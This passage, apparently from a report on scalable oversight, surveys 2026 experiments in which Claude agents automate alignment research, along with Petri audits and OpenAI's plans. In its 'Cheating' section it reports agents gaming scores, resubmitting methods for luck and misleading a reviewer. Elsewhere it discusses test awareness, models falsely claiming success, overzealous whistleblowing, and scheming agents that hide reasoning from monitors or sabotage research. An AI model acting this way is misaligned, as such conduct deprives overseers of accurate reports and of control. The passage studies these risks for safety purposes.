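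Despite this, the observer's score fell only from 0.907 to 0.899 on the changed assistant. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The training labels always described the model's original behaviour, but some of that behaviour changed despite a penalty meant to discourage this. Where the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time.

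Without the penalty, the explanations instead fitted the original model better. Guo and colleagues suspected that the labels have to stay mostly correct about the current model. To test this, they replaced the labels at every training step and controlled how many were correct. The explanations tracked the model's current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels were correct, but not at 60% or below.

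That threshold doesn't hold in general. Labels from a Llama model agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, yet Qwen trained on them still explained its own behaviour better than it explained Llama's. Its accuracy was lower, though, at 69% compared with 88% when it was trained on its own labels. An experiment with different learning rates also suggested that agreement isn't the only factor.

The explanations could also cover behaviour that the labels never mentioned. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. It then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. When the researchers altered the model's activations directly, changes that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations in the same way. The model may therefore explain an answer by reusing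 the computation that produced it.

This would favour helpers that share weights with the subject model. A separate assistant of the kind Transluce plans does not share weights, so its overseer would need to run new experiments after each important update, though the programs could supply the new answers without human labellers.

However, if the observer shares weights with the assistant, any harmful aims the assistant learned in training might spread to the observer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also recommends against rewarding the assistant based on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. An overseer that follows this advice can use the observer to decide whether to release a model, but needs another source of rewards to train the next one.

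## Claude as an automated alignment researcher: two experiments of 2026

Even with good helpers to judge or explain a subject model, someone still has to work out how to train the next one. In two experiments published in April and August 2026, Anthropic researchers gave part of that job to copies of the company's model, Claude. The Claude agents came up with training methods, tried them on other models and kept the ones that raised a score. The score measured how much a strong model can learn from a weak one in the first experiment, and how well a model avoids known kinds of misbehaviour in the second. The second experiment ended with a trial in which one Claude model wrote training data for a slightly stronger one.

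### Weak-to-strong training

Nobody can yet test directly how well people would supervise AI models more capable than themselves, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed a substitute at OpenAI, which they first released in 2023. A small model plays the part of the human:

1. The researchers train the small model on correct labels and then have it label new examples. It makes mistakes.
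2. They train a strong model on these flawed labels.
3. They train another copy of the strong model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time and the strong model reaches 80% when it learns from correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% with the small model's labels, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model is no better than the small model.

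The strong model can outdo its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task, so the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. It can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that reinforced its confidence in its own answers. On reward modelling, the task closest to oversight, plain training usually recovered only about 10%.

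Another experiment used a chain of models, in which each model labeled data for the next, slightly larger one. This improved results on chess puzzles. The chain is a simple version of the loop in which AI overseers train their own helpers.

PGR is an average, so it doesn't show which mistakes remain. In the example above, the strong model is still wrong on 25% of cases. These errors could be scattered at random, or they could be on the cases its teacher always gets wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines the second possibility, in which the strong model becomes confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots.

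### The April experiment

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether Claude could find better methods of weak-to-strong training. The teacher and student were small open-weight Qwen models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters respectively. In the main task, the student learned to tell which of two chat replies was better. The two other tasks were to tell whether a mathematical answer was correct and whether a piece of code was correct. All three are jobs for a judge or verifier, so Claude was in effect developing ways to train helper models.

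Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace without the correct labels. It could share findings and code with the other agents, and send its student's predictions to a server that returned the PGR. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human result. Agents also did worse when given a fixed sequence of research steps, because it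 helped them to run a small experiment before committing to a large one.

The 0.97 result probably overstates how well the best method would do on fresh chat data. The agents could submit as often as they liked and build on whatever scored well, so some of the gain may come from fitting the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this set was essentially a validation set, data that developers use to choose between versions of a model.

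### One of the agents' methods

One method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and estimates when to believe it:

1. The method asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly it leans each way.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of comparison, based on features such as the teacher's confidence and whether the two models agree.
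3. It combines the teacher's label with the student's own leaning to get a probability that each reply is better.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its new predictions then help to revise them, and it trains again.

For example, suppose the teacher prefers reply A and is right 70% of the time on comparisons of this kind. The student's own leaning gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The combined probability for A is

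(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37,

so the student trains on a label that favours B, against its teacher's advice. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the probability would be 0.69 and the label would favour A.

The method uses no labels known to be correct. It estimates the teacher's reliability by comparing the teacher's labels with the student's predictions, which works if the two models make different mistakes. If both rate long replies above accurate ones, their agreement makes the method assign more confidence to the wrong label.

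### Did the methods work elsewhere?

The researchers applied two methods developed on the chat task to mathematics and code. They could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, still double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgment, which was much weaker for code.

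The team also tried the unreliable-witness method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues explain that the base model's preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they didn't draw out these preferences well, because they asked for a one-letter choice without letting the model reason first. One trial can't settle this, but it shows that a method can depend on something particular to the models it was developed on.

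Anthropic chose this research problem partly because a general solution could improve the agents themselves. Much of alignment research, unlike PGR, is hard to score automatically. If weak-to-strong training worked reliably across fields, the company could use it to train agents to evaluate that research. Those agents would be helpers trained with methods that earlier helpers had developed. The April results fall well short of that, since one method failed on code and another had no clear effect on Sonnet 4.

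### The August experiment

In the second experiment, described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 train small open-weight models to stop misbehaving. The team chose ten failures that existing benchmarks measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that people could miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to judge.

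Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, and saw the score before trying again. They couldn't train it to imitate Claude or any larger model, so in most methods it learned partly from its own outputs. For *sycophancy*, agreeing with users even when they are wrong, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The best one produced cleaner examples by adjusting the model's activations as it wrote them to make it less inclined to agree.

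Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, moving from 60% to 80% would close half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalises uneven results. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it makes no progress on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero.

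| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
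| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Four safeguards

An agent that can try 150 methods will find some that raise the score without fixing the problem. Chen and colleagues used four main safeguards against this.

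For each of the ten failures, the team kept one more benchmark on an account that the agents couldn't read. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these benchmarks.

However, a hidden benchmark can fail to reveal that a fix is narrow. In a separate test, the team had agents improve a model's score on only one prompt-injection benchmark. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and 69.4% on the one that had been hidden in the main experiment, so those two scores alone would have suggested that the method worked well. But it closed only 2.0% of the gap on a third benchmark and worsened the model's performance on a fourth. Training against several benchmarks at once was therefore also an important protection.

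To preserve capability, the evaluator rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores for general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check was rather loose, because each test had only 200 to 300 questions and a score had to fall by roughly 11 to 13 points before the difference was clear. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten of the best methods, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) was later revised to say in its summary that the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualification missing from the first version.

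Before each training run, a code monitor, which was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a larger model. Because the monitor and the agents were the same underlying model, their errors may be correlated.

The agent had to describe its method, data and reasoning in a short paper before training began. The system froze the text so the agent couldn't invent a new explanation after seeing the result. A second monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. The papers also gave people something to read, since they couldn't rerun 1,601 methods themselves.

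### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety research. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven failures, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap, compared with 67% for the agents. People did best on deception, where Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was 20% better than the best human proposal.

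But the people had to submit a written idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could revise theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also somewhat too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see the agents as a cheap source of promising methods for people to refine. An agent cost about $4 per hour, compared with the $150 they paid each researcher.

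In another test, 30 runs that started from the human ideas did about as well as 30 that started without them. This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting directions helped a lot. One reason may be that the agents soon drifted from their different starting ideas. Five agents working on jailbreaks each started from a different human idea, but they converged on similar methods within about 20 attempts.

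### The Petri audit

Benchmarks ask fixed questions, so the team also tested the trained models with *Petri*, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. In a Petri audit, AI models carry out the test and score it:

1. A researcher writes an instruction describing a situation or behaviour to test.
2. An *auditor* model invents the details and talks to the model under test. It plays the user, makes up the results of any tools, and can go back and try a different approach.
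3. A judge model reads the conversation and scores it.

In the August experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. It scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10. In the jailbreak audit, for example, the auditor devised its own way to disguise a harmful request. A clear refusal scored 1, meaningful partial help scored 5 to 7, and concrete, usable help scored 8 to 10.

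The agents' best methods improved the Petri scores for almost every failure, but the improvement didn't always follow the benchmark scores. For deception, a mid-ranked method lowered the Petri score from the untrained model's 7.5 to 5.4, while the best-ranked method lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the mid-ranked method accounted for 6.2 of the 6.6 points of improvement. Beyond a certain point, the agents may have been raising their benchmark scores without making the models much safer. Having tested four methods for each of two failures, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the gains level off.

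A Petri score covers only what the instructions lead the auditor to try, and it depends on the judge recognising bad behaviour. Anthropic warned at the launch that the scores don't capture everything it wants from a model and that using current AI systems as auditors limits what the tests can find. The simulated setting can also affect the result. In one set of audits, some models tried to report their employer for plainly harmless "wrongdoing", such as putting sugar in candy. They seemed to be reacting to a familiar kind of story more than to any actual harm.

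A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) changed its scenarios to make them more realistic. Anthropic has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls its development. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

### One Claude model trains a stronger one

In most of the August experiment, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. An AI company that wanted to automate this research would instead have its current model help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early *checkpoint* (a copy saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8 as the subject. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability.

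The checkpoint had already had some initial training that included alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, because fixing one can make another worse. It could only write training data, not change how the model learned from it. After each attempt, a Petri audit scored the new model.

The score combined two things, the number of failures that improved and how much they improved. If *c*ᵢ is the share of the gap closed on failure *i*, and *m* of the ten failures improved, then

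score = (*m*/10) × (geometric mean of *c*ᵢ over the failures that improved).

A score of 65% can come from closing 65% of the gap on all ten failures, or from closing about 72% of it on nine and none on the tenth.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

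This is an impressive result for so little data, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. Sonnet 5 chose its data according to the Petri score, so it was optimizing for the audit. Elsewhere in the August experiment, Petri was an independent test because the agents hadn't seen its scores. The 65% is also the highest of more than 50 attempts, so luck probably helped. A fairer comparison would put both models through a new audit, preferably with a different judge.

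The released model had learned to handle many situations that this audit doesn't cover. Anthropic calls Sonnet 5's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure has to do much more than reduce ten known failures. Chen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't apply to alignment overall. They also didn't test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which models often undergo before release.

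Sonnet 5 might have done better with more freedom. In a separate experiment on sycophancy in a small model, agents that could only choose data for ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0% of the gap, compared with 26.4% for agents that could also change the training method. This experiment covered only one failure in one model, so it gives only a rough idea of how much the restriction mattered.

### Ways to look safer without being safer

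The easiest way to score well on a safety audit is to refuse more requests. The system therefore rejected any solution that made the new model refuse harmless requests more often. It also rejected a solution if the model got clearly worse on any of the ten failures or more often showed signs of test awareness.

The refusal check strongly affected which methods were accepted in two week-long runs with similar rules. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 trained two older open-weight models against ten kinds of harm. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. The system rejected another method that scored 48.0% because its model refused more harmless requests. Increased refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. On the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the best accepted method scored 38.7%, and every rejected method that scored higher failed the refusal check.

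The check for test awareness is weaker because it relies on what the model says in the conversation. A model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it will pass. A solution could therefore raise the score by teaching the model to behave well in conversations that look like audits. The team rejected solutions that produced visible signs of this, but the score alone can't rule out cases without such signs.

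The Opus trial also had less outside input than the experiments on small models, where some benchmarks had answer keys or fixed scoring rules. In the trial, one AI model wrote the training data, and AI also ran and judged the audit used to decide which data to keep. Any blind spot that Claude models share, such as missing flattery that sounds like honest praise, could therefore go uncorrected. People had chosen which failures to look for and written the scoring criteria, but no human judgments of the conversations counted toward the score.

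The trial covered only one step of the loop. Nobody had trained Sonnet 5 specifically for alignment research, and the improved Opus checkpoint didn't train a successor. The difference in ability was also small. In a chain of such steps, each new model would need to be at least as trustworthy a researcher as the last, which a Petri score for ten failures doesn't measure. A model could be polite and honest with users and still exaggerate its own research results.

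### Cheating

The agents tried to cheat in both experiments. In April, some found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. In the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher. In the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Others repeated the same training many times and kept the luckiest result, or used changes in the PGR to work out some of the hidden labels. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

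Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. Some shortcuts worked even on test questions that were deliberately different from the training data, because both contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

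For the August experiment, Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Some of these cases involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it wrote training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

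A low rate of cheating can still matter when a system keeps only the best result. Suppose 4 of 150 methods cheat. If cheating raises the score enough, one of the four ranks first and becomes the method everyone uses. This didn't happen in August. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found. Many agents described what they were doing openly, and one called resubmission "just a lottery". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases because Opus 4.8's bad intentions still tend to appear in its reasoning, but it warns that this might not be true of later models. An agent that left such thoughts out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

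### What could go wrong in later rounds

Chen and colleagues describe three ways in which this kind of research could fail. The first is that a problem may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with no score to improve. A failure may be so rare in today's models that nobody has measured it, and then become dangerous in a more capable one. One proposed solution is to train another helper model to predict, from what developers know at generation *N*, which failures will appear in generation *N* + 1. It would be trained on the history of earlier models, but it could learn only from failures that somebody had eventually found, and there have been few generations to learn from.

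Slow feedback is another concern. The agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and measuring them reliably could take many such runs. Alignment research might then fall behind capabilities research, where results come faster. A model that predicts which experiments will succeed could save time by ruling out weak ideas early, but its mistakes would influence which methods anybody tests.

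The third danger is an automated researcher that tries harder to cheat. The August agents made little effort to avoid detection, and the monitor read their records only after each run. A researcher that tried harder to raise its score could tamper with the scoring, report only its best runs, or fit its methods to the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues suggest testing monitoring systems against AI models that try to evade them. They also suggest using automated researchers to make future ones easier to monitor, by training them to reveal more of what they are doing in their written reasoning. The current agents would then influence how well people can monitor their successors, so that work would need checking too.

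## Laboratory plans to have AI do alignment research

Anthropic's two experiments automated one part of alignment research, the search for training methods that raise a score. OpenAI has planned since 2022 to automate most of the rest, including coming up with new ideas. This plan resembles the loop in which an overseer trains its own helpers, because each model supplies part of the evidence people use to decide whether to trust the next one.

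### OpenAI's plans since 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike and two colleagues, sets out a three-part plan to train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and train models to do alignment research. The second part was mainly recursive reward modelling, and OpenAI already had some helper models for it. One wrote chapter summaries so that a person could assess a summary of a book without having read the book. Another searched the web for quotations that supported or contradicted a claim.

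OpenAI planned to move on to automated alignment research because nobody knew an alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and the company thought finding one would probably be very difficult. A model that could do alignment research faster and better than people might find one, or at least keep up with new problems as they appeared. Researchers would gradually shift from doing research to reviewing the models' work, which OpenAI believed was much easier.

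The same document lists ways the plan could fail. An AI assistant's subtle biases might grow when people rely on it to evaluate other models. Even the least capable model that could help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned, which the research was meant to make possible.

In July 2023, OpenAI gave the plan a team, a deadline and a budget. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then using vast amounts of computing power to align much more capable systems. The company allowed four years for this and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. To align the first automated researcher, the team intended to:

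1. train it with the help of AI evaluators, and study how that training carries over to tasks nobody can supervise;
2. search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model;
3. train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and check that the team's methods catch them.

OpenAI dissolved the team before it could test the plan, and both of its leaders, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the computing power it was promised.

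OpenAI announced new target dates in autumn 2025. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI systems to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the earlier target. The company defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

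OpenAI's goal has changed. In 2023 it wanted an automated alignment researcher. It now hopes to have a system by March 2028 that would work on improving AI in general, and it notes that this system could also do safety research. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

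Anthropic's reliance on this kind of evidence is visible in the way it argues that its present models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers the possibility that a model is severely misaligned across most situations without anybody having noticed. It concludes that this is very unlikely, on the basis of four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that it is unlikely.
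- Experience with training processes that were adversarial by design suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes used to train the new models are somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The company's alignment assessment of the new models suggests that it is unlikely.

The claim about earlier models is a step from one generation to the next. The alignment assessment also depends on AI, since Anthropic's assessments include Petri audits. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

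Claude also does much of Anthropic's other research. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei regarded this as ordinary business.

Bridgers described work at Google DeepMind on the people who would have to review what AI produces. Her team built an assistant that researches a factual claim with a search tool and writes a report for a human rater. The raters know less than the assistant, and the assistant is less reliable than expert fact-checkers, so the team can check the raters' judgments against the experts' answers.

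The difficulty is getting raters to trust the assistant the right amount. For example, raters might judge 75% of claims correctly on their own, whether or not the assistant would have got them right. With its help, they might reach 95% on the claims it gets right but only 35% on those it gets wrong. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy would rise to 89%, even though they had become much worse at catching its mistakes. Bridgers's team was testing ways to prevent this, such as leaving out the assistant's verdict, showing only the evidence it cites, or presenting arguments for opposite verdicts. She didn't yet have results on which worked best.

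Someone reviewing an AI agent's research on a new model's safety is in a similar position, except that no expert fact-checkers verify the agent's work.

### How the plans resemble the helper loop

Bowkis and colleagues outline a possible full programme. Agent *N* and its human colleagues study how to align Agent *N* + 1. Their work ends in an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the company puts Agent *N* + 1 to work, and it joins the team that assesses Agent *N* + 2.

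| | Training helpers in rounds | Automating alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Product of a round | A new critic, judge or verifier | Research, and a judgment about the next agent |
| What the product rests on | Earlier helpers' labels and verdicts | Experiments that the current agent increasingly designs and runs |
| External check | Expert labels, executed code, formal proofs | The same for some individual results, but not for the final judgment |
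| Who approves | The overseer, ideally after a test with known answers | People who rely on the current agent's research |
| What passes on | Labels, weights and tests | Methods, measures and assumptions, and the decision to use the next agent |

Laboratory plans to have AI do alignment research overlap with overseers training their own helpers when the research is about training helpers, as in Anthropic's April experiment, where Claude developed ways to train judges. But these plans can also go wrong without any model learning from another's output. If Agent *N* wrongly concludes that its successor is safe, and the company uses the successor because of that conclusion, cleaning the training data wouldn't undo the mistake.

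The final judgment of whether a model is safe is also much harder to test than a helper. A company can give a bug-finding helper 1,000 programs with known faults and count how many it misses. But a safety assessment is one estimate about one model, and the company can't release a few hundred possibly dangerous models to see how often its estimates are right.

Bowkis and colleagues mention a further requirement only in a footnote. If Agent *N* + 1 will itself do alignment research, the assessment must include an estimate of whether people will be able to check that research well enough to assess Agent *N* + 2. Each assessment must therefore cover both the next agent's motives and whether the next round of checking will work.

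### The case for handing over research

In 2022 Leike called the system he had in mind a "minimal viable product" for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that people can use. It would be a model just good enough at alignment research, and just trustworthy enough, to speed up the rest of the work.

His talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, given after he left OpenAI, explains why this might be enough. People only have to align a model that is perhaps slightly better than they are at alignment research, and only well enough to trust its work, rather than work out in advance how to align a superintelligent system. That model can then help align a somewhat better one. If the steps are small, the problem at each step stays close to problems already solved.

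The argument is appealing because any company that keeps building stronger models will keep facing new alignment problems and will need a lot of research done quickly. But it depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Leike admits that this is difficult and that correct labels often don't exist. He proposes training the automated researcher on people's judgments of its work, then improving those judgments with AI assistants, and measuring progress by planting flaws and seeing who finds them.

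Leike presents mixed evidence for AI-assisted judgment. OpenAI tested whether the critics it had trained to find bugs helped people tell correct programs from incorrect ones without running the code. People with a critic did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise, and Leike summarized the result as "a resounding 'maybe'".

Another experiment trained a model to write solutions that are easier to check. An "honest" model tried to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small verifier, while a "sneaky" one tried to convince the same verifier of wrong solutions. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions. When the honest model trained only to get the right answer, people became less accurate. However, the model trained for checkable solutions performed well below its full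 ability, and school mathematics problems are very different from research projects.

Leike also argues that these methods would help against deceptive models, which might otherwise sabotage the research. If spotting bad behaviour is easier than hiding it, and a monitoring model uses its full abilities, then an agent of similar size shouldn't be able to hide much from it. An agent that puts all its ability into the task also has none left for plotting. He concedes that a deceptive agent could behave well almost all the time and wait for the right moment, though it would still have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether the moment had come. It is unknown whether that effort would be large enough to notice.

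Two 2025 essays, Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* and Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, discuss when a company could hand alignment research over to AI. Both influenced the outline by Bowkis and colleagues, which has three conditions. The first agent must not be scheming. The gap between one agent and the next must be small enough for the current agent to manage the research. People should give up primary responsibility only when agents outperform them at every relevant task.

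The last condition is the hardest to verify. A company can establish that agents write better code than its staff, but to establish that they are better at deciding what an experiment implies about a model's motives, it needs a way to tell which answers are right. If it had one, it would have much less need for the agents' judgment.

### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about a case in which the research looks convincing and the safety assessment is favourable, but both are wrong. They leave aside sabotage of the research by an agent. They also leave aside the case where people and agents together fail to find a way to align the next model, because the company would then know that it had failed.

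This could happen because alignment researchers have to use substitutes for what they want to measure. A company can't put a model in charge of something dangerous to find out whether it will cause harm, so researchers give it honesty tests, examine its activations, or experiment on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about the real situation, a fuzzy task that people may get wrong in consistent ways. Research on making models more capable has fewer such tasks, since a benchmark usually measures roughly what the developers want.

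Other sciences have made mistakes of this kind and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and it took an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905 to change their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to recover, because a company could act on a wrong conclusion before anyone finds the mistake.

Human researchers have these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to find in AI agents' work. Agents may make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an agent could save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more research than people can read carefully. Eventually they may use concepts that people can't follow, or invent measures that other agents then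 try to score well on. A flaw in such a measure would affect every later study that used it.

Current models sometimes produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Bowkis and colleagues, who quote these figures from the companies' own reports, accept that people can currently catch most errors of this sort fairly easily.

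They have not measured how often AI research contains errors that reviewers miss, and such errors would be hard to count because reviewers miss them. Their comparison with human research therefore rests on plausible reasons, and there are also plausible reasons against it. In Anthropic's August experiment, a monitor read the agents' written reasoning, which nobody can do with a human scientist. But the monitor was also an AI model, and the written record helps only to the extent that the monitor can notice what is wrong.

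### Ten papers that share an assumption

The overall assessment can be wrong even if every paper is sound by its own standards. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent *N* has written ten papers, each providing evidence that Agent *N* + 1 is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. Scheming looks very unlikely if people treat the ten results as independent, but all ten lose their value as evidence if the theory is wrong.

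Some made-up numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that Agent *N* + 1 is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which an agent that isn't scheming always passes. A scheming agent passes half the time if the paper's assumption is true, and every time if it is false. Any one assumption has a 10% chance of being false. A scheming agent then passes a single test with probability

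0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

If the ten papers make ten unrelated assumptions, a scheming agent passes all the tests with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%. The chance that an agent with a perfect record is scheming is therefore

(0.2 × 0.0025) / (0.2 × 0.0025 + 0.8) = 0.06%.

If the papers all make the same assumption, a scheming agent passes every test with probability

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 = 10.1%,

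and the chance that an agent with a perfect record is scheming comes to 2.5%, about forty times as high. Each paper on its own is exactly as informative as before. The difference is small at first, with 4% against 5% after three papers, and grows as the evidence piles up. In the shared case, even a thousand papers couldn't bring the figure below 2.4%.

Studying the assumption itself would help far more. If this reduced the chance that the theory is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming after ten passed tests would fall from 2.5% to about 0.3%. This suggests that an overseer with limited time should ask what the papers have in common before asking for an eleventh. But a shared assumption may have gone unnoticed, because agents with the same weights and training data can all make it without writing it down, and their human reviewers can make it too.

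The same question arises on a smaller scale in Anthropic's August report. Its four supporting claims range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely", and together they support "very unlikely". That is reasonable if the claims would fail for different reasons. But if the models have learned to recognise tests, for example, the good alignment assessment results and the good record of earlier models might both be misleading. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

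The oversight methods from 2018 don't solve the problem of judging a safety assessment that combines many uncertain findings. In debate, a related proposal, two models argue about a claim by breaking it into steps, and a person can judge the whole argument by checking the step in dispute. But checking each finding in a safety assessment doesn't reveal how the findings depend on each other. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the findings easier to combine, but then people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from forecasting and from safety engineering, where analysts map which pieces of evidence depend on which others.

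They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its lessons. A different agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from these studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People could read the shorter version properly, but it would still contain any assumption that ran through all the original research.

### Automating the measurable tasks first

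A natural response is to start by giving agents the tasks that software or experts can check, and leave the rest to people for now. Chen and colleagues did this deliberately in August by choosing failures that existing benchmarks measure. This approach gets useful work done and gives people more time for the judgments that agents can't yet make.

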